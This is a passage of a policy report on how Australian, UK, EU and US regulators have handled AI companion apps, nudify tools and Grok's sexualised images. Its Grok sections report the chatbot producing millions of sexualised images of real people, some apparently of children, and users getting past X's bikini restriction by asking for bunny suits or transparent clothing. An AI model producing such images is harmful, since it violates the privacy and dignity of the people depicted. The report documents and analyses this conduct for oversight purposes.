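All four companies made or promised changes, and eSafety described Chub AI's withdrawal and the moves on age checks as positive developments. But the notices coincided with new Australian codes and legal pressure in the United States, so it is hard to say how much the notices contributed to the changes.

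Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, 15 days before eSafety sent the formal notice, so the notice can't have caused the block. eSafety's March 2026 press release wrongly lists the block among the changes made after the companies received their notices. According to the April brief, Chub AI withdrew while eSafety was discussing the Expectations with it, and that contact probably influenced the decision. eSafety sent the notice anyway because Chub AI might have returned to Australia.

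Chai ended free access in Australia on 8 March 2026, the day before the age-restricted codes for AI companions took effect. The timing suggests that Chai was responding mainly to the codes, which carry a maximum penalty 60 times that for a single failure to answer a notice. Chai also told eSafety that it had improved its reporting system and now redirected some harmful prompts.

In early 2026, Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users and removed chat for those under 18. It also said it was developing a tool to detect distress in conversations. Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* reports that eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant singled out the company for "taking important steps". But Character.AI had already received a similar demand from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when the notice arrived. Companion companies also faced lawsuits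 over users' deaths. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports settlements in five wrongful-death cases and new chatbot laws in California, New York and Connecticut.

Nomi promised more age checks and said it had improved its detection of child abuse and self-harm material. It also added a hidden instruction telling its companions to reject both. The notice may have mattered more here, since eSafety had asked directly about these safeguards, but the codes also gave Nomi a reason to make some of these changes.

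Shortly before the codes took effect, Reuters reviewed 50 AI products and found that 30 had taken no apparent steps to comply and only nine had introduced or announced age checks, according to *Australia Turns Its AI Crackdown on the Gatekeepers* (2026). The comparison is rough, but the four companies that received notices did better. This is weak evidence that direct attention from the regulator helps, because there were only four companies and eSafety did not choose them at random.

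The answers could also help eSafety enforce its rules. The DIS Standard was already in force during the reporting period. If Nomi counts as a high impact service, it is hard to see how it could meet the duty to prevent child sexual exploitation material when half its models had no output checks for new abuse material. eSafety says it is using the findings to monitor compliance, but it did not announce an investigation into any of the four companies when it published them.

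### What other regulators have demanded

The European Commission asked much larger companies about generative AI, but it made less of the information public. In March 2024, it used the Digital Services Act to ask Bing, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X how they assessed and reduced risks such as false answers from chatbots and deepfakes that could mislead voters. In May, it sent Microsoft a binding demand for internal documents and data about Bing's AI features that the company had left out of its first response.

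An incomplete or misleading answer can bring a fine of up to 1% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, which for Microsoft would be far more than eSafety's maximum. But the Act protects the answers as professional secrets, so the public learned only what the Commission had asked. Now that ChatGPT is a designated search engine, the Commission can make the same kind of demand of OpenAI.

Ofcom has stronger technical powers than those behind eSafety's notices. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, it can require a company to run a test and let officials watch the results in real time. It could therefore ask the provider of the imaginary Harbour app to show how its chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager. But the power exists to support Ofcom's work under the Act, so it is of little use for an app like Lantern unless ministers extend the Act to cover such apps.

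Ofcom does not routinely publish companies' answers. The Act separately provides for public transparency reports, but only from large or high-risk services that Ofcom has placed on a register.

In the United States, the FTC enforces consumer protection law and can also order companies to provide information for general studies. In September 2025, the FTC (2025) sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about their companion chatbots. They had to explain how they:

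- make money from users' engagement
- develop and approve characters
- test for harm before and after launch
- enforce age limits
- use what people tell the chatbots.

These orders went to several leading model developers and included a question about engagement, which eSafety's published findings barely cover. The question matters because a company that earns more when children talk to a chatbot for longer has a reason to make the chatbot hard to stop using.

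More than a year after the study began, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings from it. The FTC can publish a report on such a study, as it did in January 2025 on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies (FTC, 2025). For now, the public knows far less about how OpenAI or Meta answered the FTC than about Nomi, which has seven employees.

The FTC has since opened a separate investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the dangers their products may pose. A spokesperson confirmed the investigation but declined to comment further, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*. The agency was preparing to request documents and testimony from executives, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026).

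### Has eSafety questioned the general-purpose developers?

eSafety has asked some of them about AI, but only as part of wider questions about terrorist material. It sent notices on that subject to six companies in March 2024, and the questions to Google covered its Gemini chatbot. Google replied that between April 2023 and February 2024 it had received 258 user reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist or violent extremist material made with Gemini, and 86 of suspected child abuse material. These were complaints, and Google did not say how many it had confirmed. X received similar questions about Grok and challenged the notice before a tribunal, which sent the decision back to eSafety.

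eSafety has also sent periodic notices to Google, Meta and Microsoft, but these concern child abuse and sexual extortion across their services. In March 2026, the page on AI companies in eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* listed only the companion report, so it had no answers from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The April 2026 brief prepared officials to explain why ChatGPT and Grok had not received the companion notices. It says that eSafety generally considers four recipients appropriate for a one-off round, because more would delay the results, and that it could send notices to other AI companies later. It also lists Australian usage as a factor in choosing recipients. On that factor alone, ChatGPT would have been a stronger candidate than Nomi, which only 0.3% of the children surveyed had ever used. Still, companion apps may pose a greater risk to each child who uses them, and eSafety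 can investigate the larger companies in other ways. In January 2026, for example, it began investigating whether xAI had complied with the DIS Standard (eSafety, 2026).

### How far to trust the answers

eSafety did not carry out technical tests or independent research to check what the four companies told it. They must answer truthfully, and eSafety has previously found that X gave an inaccurate and incomplete response to a notice. But it is much harder to spot a false claim about a private filter than a missing answer.

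The admissions are more credible than the assurances, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness. Chub AI is probably telling the truth when it says it had no safety staff. Character.AI may also be telling the truth that it used classifiers on the outputs of all its relevant models, but this does not show how often the classifiers missed something. eSafety asked for error rates, but Chub AI had none, Nomi no longer recorded them, Chai replied with "high", "medium" or "low", and Character.AI said it used other measures. eSafety therefore did not comment in its report on how well the tools worked.

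A small company may have nothing more to disclose. It can't report an error rate that nobody has measured, and a company with seven employees may not have written down why it chose a particular model. Learning that a company has no such records is still useful, since it suggests the company does not know how well its safeguards work.

Larger companies are more likely to have relevant records, but those records may not appear in a carefully written answer. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, in her statement on the FTC's study, referred to reports that employees might have warned chatbot companies they were not doing enough to protect young users. Lawsuits can be better at uncovering this kind of evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that when Character.AI's parent company went bankrupt in October 2026, US state attorneys general cited Character.AI's own records from a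 lawsuit by Kentucky.

The companion notices were also one-off, so the companies don't have to report again on whether they kept their promises. Periodic notices address this by asking the same questions every six months for two years. Through them, eSafety has recorded some progress, such as Discord starting to check videos against a database of known abuse material. But it was still finding significant gaps at Apple, Meta and Google in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech’s response to child sexual abuse*), so repeated publicity does not guarantee that a company will fix a problem. Inman Grant has since argued that company assurances are not enough to establish whether safeguards work (Telecompaper, *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*).

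The notices revealed least about how developers had originally trained the models. All of Chub AI's models were versions that members of online communities had adapted, and two-thirds of Nomi's were unmodified commercial models. Nomi said it had not done the initial training even for the model it called its own. Both companies could describe only the data they had used for fine-tuning, or further training to adapt an existing model. Even Character.AI relied on other companies' checks for some of its training data.

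eSafety acknowledges that companies using other developers' models may not know what went into them. To find out, it would have to question the original developers. It could do so where they offer a service to Australians, because the Expectations cover some services that deploy or distribute generative AI models. A developer that only licenses its model to other businesses would be harder to question in this way.

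## What can removal notices do about tools that generate images?

A removal notice can force a website to take down a fake nude within a day, but it does not stop the tool that made it from making another. eSafety and Ofcom have therefore begun to act against the tools as well. Their cases, mostly brought under rules meant to protect children, have driven several nudify services out of Australia or the UK, at least for a while. Laws aimed directly at nudify tools took effect in Australia and the EU only around the start of December 2026.

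### How a removal notice works in Australia

Suppose the woman in the earlier example finds the fake nude on a social network, where her colleague has posted it. She can complain to eSafety, or authorise someone to complain for her. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, an image can be "intimate" even if it has been altered or only appears to show a person's private parts or private activity, so she has the same rights over a fake as over a real photograph.

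If eSafety is satisfied that the woman in the picture did not consent, it can send a removal notice to the social network, the company hosting the picture or the man who posted it. The case must have some connection with Australia, for example because she or the man lives there. The recipient has 24 hours to remove the picture, unless eSafety allows longer.

Victims of cyberbullying and serious adult abuse have had to complain to the service first, and eSafety could step in only if the material was still up 48 hours later. In September 2026, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* proposed cutting that wait to 24 hours. The draft also let eSafety act without a prior complaint to the service if the service had no working complaints system, or if complaining would create a risk of further harm. If someone reposted the material within six months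 of a notice, even cropped or as a screenshot, eSafety could send a new notice straight away.

eSafety can also order the removal of class 1 material, such as sexual images of children, without a complaint from the person shown.

These notices seem to work well on the images they target. eSafety reports a success rate of up to 98% in removing image-based abuse material. But the figure covers real photographs as well as fakes, and eSafety does not report how often copies reappear elsewhere.

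### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The US Take It Down Act became law in May 2025 and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. It covers both real intimate images and AI-generated fakes. The main difference from the Australian scheme is that the victim deals directly with the platform.

| | Australia's notices for intimate images | US Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The person shown, or someone they authorise, complains to eSafety | The person shown, or someone acting for them, writes to the platform |
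| Who checks the request | eSafety | The platform |
| Who must remove the image | The service, the host or the person who posted it | The platform |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the notice | 48 hours after a valid request |
| Copies | eSafety can send further notices | The platform must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |

The American deadline is longer, but the process may still be faster because the deadline runs from the victim's request, not from the end of a regulator's review. But nobody independent checks the request, so a platform with 48 hours to decide has good reason to remove a lawful picture to be safe. The FTC can take action against platforms that fail to remove images.

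Both laws can apply to the company behind an image generator, but only as a host of images. The US Act covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, or that regularly publish intimate images without consent. A nudify site with a public gallery might qualify, but one that shows each picture only to the user who requested it probably would not. Australia's law covers more kinds of service, including ordinary websites and apps, so eSafety could send a notice to a nudify app that stored a woman's picture. She could not use the removal process in either country to stop the app from making a new one.

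### Why a notice does not stop the tool

A removal notice has to identify an image and where people can find it. By the time a woman complains about an image of her, the man who generated it may have saved it to his phone, and the app he used may have deleted its copy, in which case the app has nothing to remove.

The model has no copy of the picture either. It consists of parameters, which are numbers the developer set during training, and it uses them to generate a new image from whatever photograph the user uploads. Models sometimes memorise training images, but this woman's photograph was probably never in the training data. If the man uploads her photograph again, he will get a slightly different fake, which the American duty to remove identical copies doesn't cover.

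To protect a woman from an image generator, a removal notice would have to order the company not to make sexual images of her. The company would then need to recognise her face in any photograph a user uploaded, so she would have to trust a company whose tool makes fake nudes with her biometric data. Requiring the tool to refuse such requests for everyone would be far simpler, but that would be a duty on the service rather than a removal notice.

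Handling complaints one image at a time is also a slow way to deal with a growing problem. In September 2025, eSafety said it had received more than twice as many reports from under-18s about digitally altered images in the previous 18 months as in the seven years before. Four-fifths of the reports involved the targeting of girls or women. *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (Green, 2026) describes a widespread view that rules for dealing with harm after it happens will always lag behind the technology.

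Platforms can do some of this work without waiting for complaints. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned them that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. These measures could spare victims from reporting every copy, but platforms can still act only once someone has tried to share the image.

### Can a regulator order a company to change a model?

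Some regulators can, although their powers come from other laws and none is a quick response to a single image.

China has the most direct power, because the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market and its rules require providers to retrain a model when they discover illegal output. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. This power covers breaches of the Act's rules on general-purpose models and serious risks across the EU, so one woman's complaint would not be enough.

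Australia's DIS Standard requires providers of high impact services to adjust their models after testing. As a last resort, eSafety can ask the Federal Court to order a service to stop operating in Australia. Ofcom can require a company in breach to take specific steps, but only steps that relate to a duty the company already has. For a nudify site that falls only under the UK's pornography rules, that duty is mainly to check users' ages.

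In a 2021 settlement with the FTC, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models developed with its users' photographs. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled people about how it used their photographs. The FTC might be able to bring a similar case against a developer that obtained an image generator's training data deceptively, but not simply because the generator makes harmful pictures.

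### eSafety's cases against nudify services

eSafety set up an enforcement taskforce in June 2025, when a grace period for its codes and standards ended. Three months later, it sent a formal warning to a UK-based company that ran two of the world's most visited nudify sites. The sites were getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australia.

Australian schoolchildren had used the sites to make sexual images of other students. The company's marketing had encouraged this kind of use, with offers to undress "any girl" and an option for "schoolgirl" images. eSafety found that the company had breached the DIS Standard because it lacked safeguards against generating child sexual exploitation material. eSafety did not have to trace each picture or ask anyone to delete it. It could have gone straight to court but began with a warning.

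The company withdrew its services from Australia in November 2025. By then eSafety counted three services, with about the same total traffic. eSafety had also raised concerns with Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which changed its terms of use.

In the next case, in May 2026, eSafety (2026) used a different rule, the Age-Restricted Material Codes. It issued its first direction to comply under the codes to an Argentina-based nudify provider that had ignored eSafety's attempts to contact it. The direction gave the provider 14 days to introduce measures to keep children out. eSafety has to issue a direction before it can seek a penalty under a code.

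The provider's service and two associated ones then withdrew from Australia, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. Their landing pages remained visible, but the content was blurred and users could not log in. In early June, eSafety sent a direction to another company, which promised to comply within three weeks. eSafety says the seven nudify services Australians used most have now left the country or taken steps to follow the rules.

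The change of rule matters because the two demands are different. The UK-based company had to stop its tools from making sexual images of children. The direction to the Argentina-based provider required it only to stop children from using its tool, and it can return to Australia once it has age checks. The Standard still bans it from generating images of child abuse, but neither rule prevents an adult from using the service on a photograph of a woman he works with.

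### Ofcom's cases against AI pornography services

Ofcom has relied on age checks too. In May 2025, it opened a case against Itai Tech Ltd, the provider of a nudify site. The company blocked users with UK internet addresses soon afterwards, but did not answer a formal demand for information that Ofcom sent in June. It supplied the information only after Ofcom issued a provisional decision against it in September.

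In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to keep children away from pornography, and took the UK block into account when setting the amount (Ofcom, 2025). It added £5,000 for the late response. *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* (Ofcom, 2025) records that the company paid and that Ofcom closed the case in January 2026. Neither fine was for making fake nudes of people without their consent.

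Itai Tech's fine was small, even compared with those for ordinary pornography sites. CaraComp's *Age Verification Laws* (2026) reports that Ofcom recently fined four pornography providers a total of £875,000 for failing to check ages, including £400,000 for one company. The investigation probably mattered more than the fine, since Itai Tech had blocked British users months before Ofcom reached a decision.

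Ofcom's second case, *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026), concerns an AI companion company. Ofcom opened it in January 2026 to examine whether Novi lacked effective age checks to stop children from encountering pornography, and whether it had failed to carry out and record an assessment of whether children were likely to use its service. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The case was still open in June 2026, and Ofcom does not appear to have announced a result since.

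The second allegation matters because the assessment determines whether a service has the Act's wider duties to protect children. A company that never does one can avoid considering how its chatbot might harm a 13-year-old. The case does not address whether Novi's companions make users emotionally dependent, the harm people most often associate with such services.

### What did the withdrawals achieve?

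Acting against a tool can affect far more people than removing one image. One warning from eSafety led a company to withdraw services that received about 100,000 Australian visits a month. When the company left, eSafety Commissioner Julie Inman Grant predicted "a tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren who became victims. That seems plausible, but eSafety has not published figures on what happened in schools afterwards.

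By May 2026, the three withdrawn services were back in Australia under a new owner, with age checks. The checks are an improvement if they work, because much of the abuse that prompted the case came from schoolchildren, but adults could use the services again.

Some users may also have moved to competitors. Australian traffic to the Argentina-based service rose sharply in the six months before eSafety acted against it, roughly the period after the UK-based company left. eSafety does not link the two events, and demand for such tools may have been growing anyway. The service had nearly 40,000 Australian visits in March 2026, and eSafety later put the figure at 50,000 a month. Even if all those visits came from the UK-based company's former users, they would equal only about half of that company's old traffic. The other former users may have stopped using such tools or moved to sites eSafety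 was not watching.

The number of visits to a tool is a poor measure of harm, because one visitor might make nothing while another makes fake images of a whole class.

Ofcom has found that a company can avoid stronger action by blocking British users or taking its site down, even though it could easily reopen later. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained in a letter to a House of Lords committee that Ofcom can ask a court to restrict a site only while the site is breaking the rules (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). He suggested that Parliament allow orders in advance against sites that have blocked British users or shut down. He also wanted the law to make clear that an order can extend, without a new court case, to mirror sites, which carry the same content or branding at another address.

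His letter was about online services in general and gave no figures on nudify sites. But Itai Tech has blocked British users and could let them back in. Ofcom says it will keep monitoring the site.

Withdrawals still have some value. A 14-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate on impulse may give up when the first site he tries is blocked, though a determined adult will probably keep looking. Inman Grant describes her aim as "adding friction" by making the tools harder to use and profit from. eSafety has had some success at this, but it will have to keep checking for new services and new owners.

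### Which countries have banned nudify tools?

Australia's new law addresses the gap the earlier cases left for adults. In September 2025, the government announced plans to restrict nudify services, and Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care bill on 25 November 2026, according to So (2026) in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. By early December, eSafety could issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites designed or used mainly to generate fake nudes, as Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports. eSafety no longer has to show that a tool puts children at risk.

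Under the September draft, eSafety would send the notice to an app store or search engine, not to the company behind the tool. The recipient would have 24 hours to remove the app, links to it or advertising for it. The maximum penalty for ignoring a notice would be 6,000 penalty units, which comes to A$9.9 million for a corporation. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, so the final details may differ. The draft did not mention the blocking notices that Telecompaper describes.

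This design helps because the company behind a nudify tool may be hard to find and may ignore letters from Australia, as the Argentina-based provider did, whereas Apple and Google have offices there and a great deal to lose. But it restricts the supply of the tools without making it illegal to run one, and people who already have the app can presumably keep using it. In about a year, a general duty of care will also replace the codes and standards that eSafety used in its earlier cases, so it will need to use the new powers or that duty instead.

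The EU appears to have gone further by banning the tools themselves. According to a headline from CaraComp, a facial recognition company, the AI Act's ban on nudify apps began on 2 December 2026. The Act's prohibitions generally apply to companies that put an AI system on the EU market, so regulators should be able to act against a tool's maker as well as the shops that distribute it. The ban is too recent to judge how well it works, and it won't remove fakes already online.

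The UK has turned to the criminal law. Since February 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. If the man in the example lived there, he would commit an offence by using the app, even if he never posted the result. In January 2026, the government also said it would use the Crime and Policing Bill, which became law in April, to criminalise the supply of tools designed to make such deepfakes. Police and prosecutors, not Ofcom, would enforce that offence.

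In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent, but it does not ban the tools that generate them.

Lawmakers have mostly tried to define nudify tools by their purpose. This makes sense for an app that advertises a "schoolgirl" option, because its purpose is clear. It is much harder to apply to a general image generator that will also undress people in photos on request. Such a generator might produce more fake nudes in a week than a small nudify app does in a year, and still fall outside Australia's new power because most of its users ask for something else.

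## What could regulators do about Grok's sexualised images?

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a general image generator of this kind. Around New Year 2026, it produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people on the social network X. X restricted the tool within about two weeks, after several governments opened inquiries or blocked it, but Grok's own app and website kept producing such images. Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision by mid-October, and the European Commission's case was still open in early December.

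### How many images, and of whom?

xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website in August 2025, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group. On X, anyone could call up Grok by mentioning its account in a reply, and during December more and more users did so to undress people in photographs. X added a photo-editing feature on 29 December, as The Independent reported. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared.

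In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, published in the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's X account in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

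The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, which implies a total of about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Almost two million of those showed women, close to the Times estimate. TechSpot reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, watched the account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, while other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour between them. Her count comes to about 160,000 a day, fairly close to the 200,000 from the Times and 270,000 from CCDH.

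None of these figures is a count of illegal images. CCDH included images of people in swimwear and could not tell whether the original photograph was already revealing or whether the person had consented, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is CCDH's extrapolation, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

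AI Forensics found that 95% of mentions of Grok's account in its data from late December were replies to other people's posts, and that 83% of the people asking for images appeared to be men. Plain requests worked, so users didn't need to trick the chatbot.

### Why Grok makes a good test

xAI trained the model, owned X, and also offered Grok through a separate app and website. If a regulator could act against one version and not another, the reason was therefore the law and not a dispute between companies about who was responsible.

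*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that making a fake nude used to involve finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and then posting it somewhere else, whereas on X a single public reply did all four.

In the UK and the EU, online safety law covered sexualised images that Grok posted on X but largely did not cover those it made privately in the Grok app, even though the company and the technology were the same. For example, if a man replies to a colleague's holiday photograph on X, telling Grok to make her dress transparent, the result appears under her post, where her friends can see it. If he uploads the same photograph to the Grok app, he gets a similar picture that only he can see.

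The test isn't perfect. Victims could find the images on X and outsiders could count them, but they couldn't see what people were doing with the app, which is partly why it attracted less attention.

### Ofcom could investigate X but not the app

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X is a user-to-user service, so the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, have applied to it since March 2025.

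Ofcom sent X binding demands for information. In February and March its researchers also planned to test X and Grok, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom therefore does not have to rely on X's description of its safeguards, whereas eSafety relied on the AI companion companies' descriptions of theirs.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of reports and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom staff had found pornography on X that some accounts could view without an age check, and that X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then stopped investigating whether X had broken its duties to protect children, without reaching a decision. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described X's fix as new restrictions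 on Grok, but Ofcom mentions only X's age checks and says the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

xAI answered Ofcom's first questions on 9 January, but on 3 February Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the standalone Grok app over illegal images, because of the gap in the Online Safety Act that ministers now plan to close. It could only consider whether xAI had broken the rule requiring age checks for pornography.

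The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation the same day. It covers X and xAI, and the development and deployment of Grok. Its questions include whether the companies used people's personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful images. These questions apply whether or not anyone shares the images, so the ICO could examine parts of Grok that the online safety regulator could not.

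### eSafety had more powers but few complaints

eSafety wrote to X early in 2026 to ask what safeguards it had against the misuse of Grok. It also said it would send removal notices for images that met the legal tests. Australia's codes and standards apply to X and to Grok, so eSafety had no gap like Ofcom's, and in January it began investigating whether xAI had complied with the DIS Standard.

eSafety had received only "several" reports about Grok in the previous couple of weeks, up from almost none. Many victims may not have known about the images or may have lived outside Australia, but the contrast with millions of images shows how little a complaints system picks up.

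Removal also depends on the platform's cooperation. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. The platform removed none of them within three weeks, but quickly removed images the researchers had reported for breach of copyright. A binding notice should get a better response than an ordinary user's report, but a victim has to know she can ask for one.

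### The Commission's case turns on a missing risk assessment

On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, extending an existing order. On 26 January it opened formal proceedings to examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, including the spread of illegal content and gender-based violence (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also examining whether X sent it a special risk report before launching features that would critically affect those risks.

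X seems to have a weak case on the first point. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One described the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. AI Forensics found that X had recognised generative AI in general as a significant source of risk, which makes it harder to defend leaving out its own chatbot.

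According to AI Forensics, the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's website and apps. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", so X should have assessed its risks. ChatGPT's designation leaves open the same question about the Act's scope, and the Grok decision could be the first to answer it.

That decision may take a while. The Commission's first fine against X, €120 million for its blue checkmarks and other breaches, followed a two-year investigation (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

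Regulators could target the model itself under the AI Act. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the risks to consider. AI Forensics urged the Commission's AI Office to investigate whether xAI had kept that commitment.

The Act's ban on nudify tools, in force since 2 December, also covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban applies whether or not anyone posts the image, so it should cover Grok's app as well as X. National authorities have to enforce much of it, but The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still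 had no proper framework for doing so. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reported that the Commission also demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta on the first day of the ban.

### Blocks, prosecutors and a state attorney general

Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster than any of these regulators. Both had temporarily blocked Grok by 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation. A block needs no finding about the company's systems and can stop most people in the country from using the tool. But it also stops harmless uses of the chatbot, and it does nothing about images of Malaysian or Indonesian women that people make elsewhere.

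French authorities opened an investigation into the deepfakes on 2 January, after two members of parliament complained. Unlike a risk assessment, a criminal inquiry can examine intent. By March, French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January, and the OECD's *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026) also lists an inquiry in Brazil.

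| Regulator | Power used | Link in the supply chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Investigation under the Online Safety Act | X, including Grok's posts there | X fixed a fault in its age gates; illegal content case open in October 2026 |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection investigation | X and xAI, including Grok's development | Opened 3 February 2026 |
| eSafety | Letter, removal notices, investigation under the DIS Standard | X as host, xAI as service provider | Investigation of xAI opened January 2026 |
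| European Commission | Order to keep documents, then Digital Services Act proceedings | X and the Grok features built into it | Undecided in early December 2026 |
| Malaysia and Indonesia | Temporary blocks | Users' access to Grok | Immediate loss of access in both countries |
| French prosecutors | Criminal investigation | People and companies suspected of offences | Opened 2 January 2026 |
| California attorney general | State investigation | xAI as developer | Opened 14 January 2026 |

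### What X changed, and what probably caused it

X made its first change on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), limiting image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. By then the French inquiry was under way, Ofcom had contacted X, and the Commission was issuing its order to keep documents. After the change, the number of images fell sharply, and verified users' share of image generation rose from 22% to nearly 100%. But AI Forensics objected that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

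The second change came on 14 or 15 January, when X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". In the preceding days, Ofcom had opened a formal investigation, two Asian countries had blocked Grok and California had begun an inquiry. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had already fallen sharply by 13 and 14 January, to under 10%, so some safeguards probably came before the announcement. The change in who could use the tool may also have caused part of the fall.

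A press report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website says X changed course "under pressure from European regulators". This is plausible but largely inferred from timing. There were at least five official actions in two weeks, along with public outrage. X and xAI did not respond when the Times asked for comment, and nobody outside the company can tell which of these pressures mattered most, or whether X would have acted on the outrage alone.

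X restricted the tool within days once it decided to, which suggests that no technical barrier had prevented it from doing so earlier and that the delay was a choice or an oversight. Its legal duties did not lead X to act on their own, since the British ones had been in force for nine months when the images began to spread.

The Times found that Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private after the second change, and the Internet Watch Foundation reported that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. X may have fixed only the version on its own platform because that was the one regulators could reach. But the app also carried legal risk, since California was investigating xAI itself and two countries had blocked Grok. The difference could be explained at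 least as well by the fact that images on X were public.

The October repair to X's age gates is the clearest example of Ofcom's intervention leading to a change. Ofcom found a specific fault and told X about it, and X fixed it. However, that fault was not the problem that had prompted the investigation.

### How well did the restrictions work?

Fontana and colleagues collected two million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026, well after both changes. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. A model flagged possible cases, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 conversations, about 3% of those analysed, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced it. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person pictured, so they may have consented.

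This study's 3% can't be compared with CCDH's 65% to measure the improvement, because CCDH counted any sexualised image, while this study counted only cases involving an explicit request concerning a real person. The problem did continue, with cases appearing throughout the five weeks.

The requests that succeeded suggest why. Only 5% asked for swimwear, which X had named in its announcement, while 54% asked for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit. Others asked for wet or transparent clothing, or for a couple of open buttons. These figures exclude requests that Grok refused, so this pattern would be expected if X had blocked bikinis but missed the obvious substitutes. The Times had already found in January that Grok would still dress women in leotards. According to The News International, Reuters later found that Grok would produce sexualised images even when users told it that the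 person had not consented.

### Should the user be the one to answer for it?

Musk said on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms also make users responsible for what they generate. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

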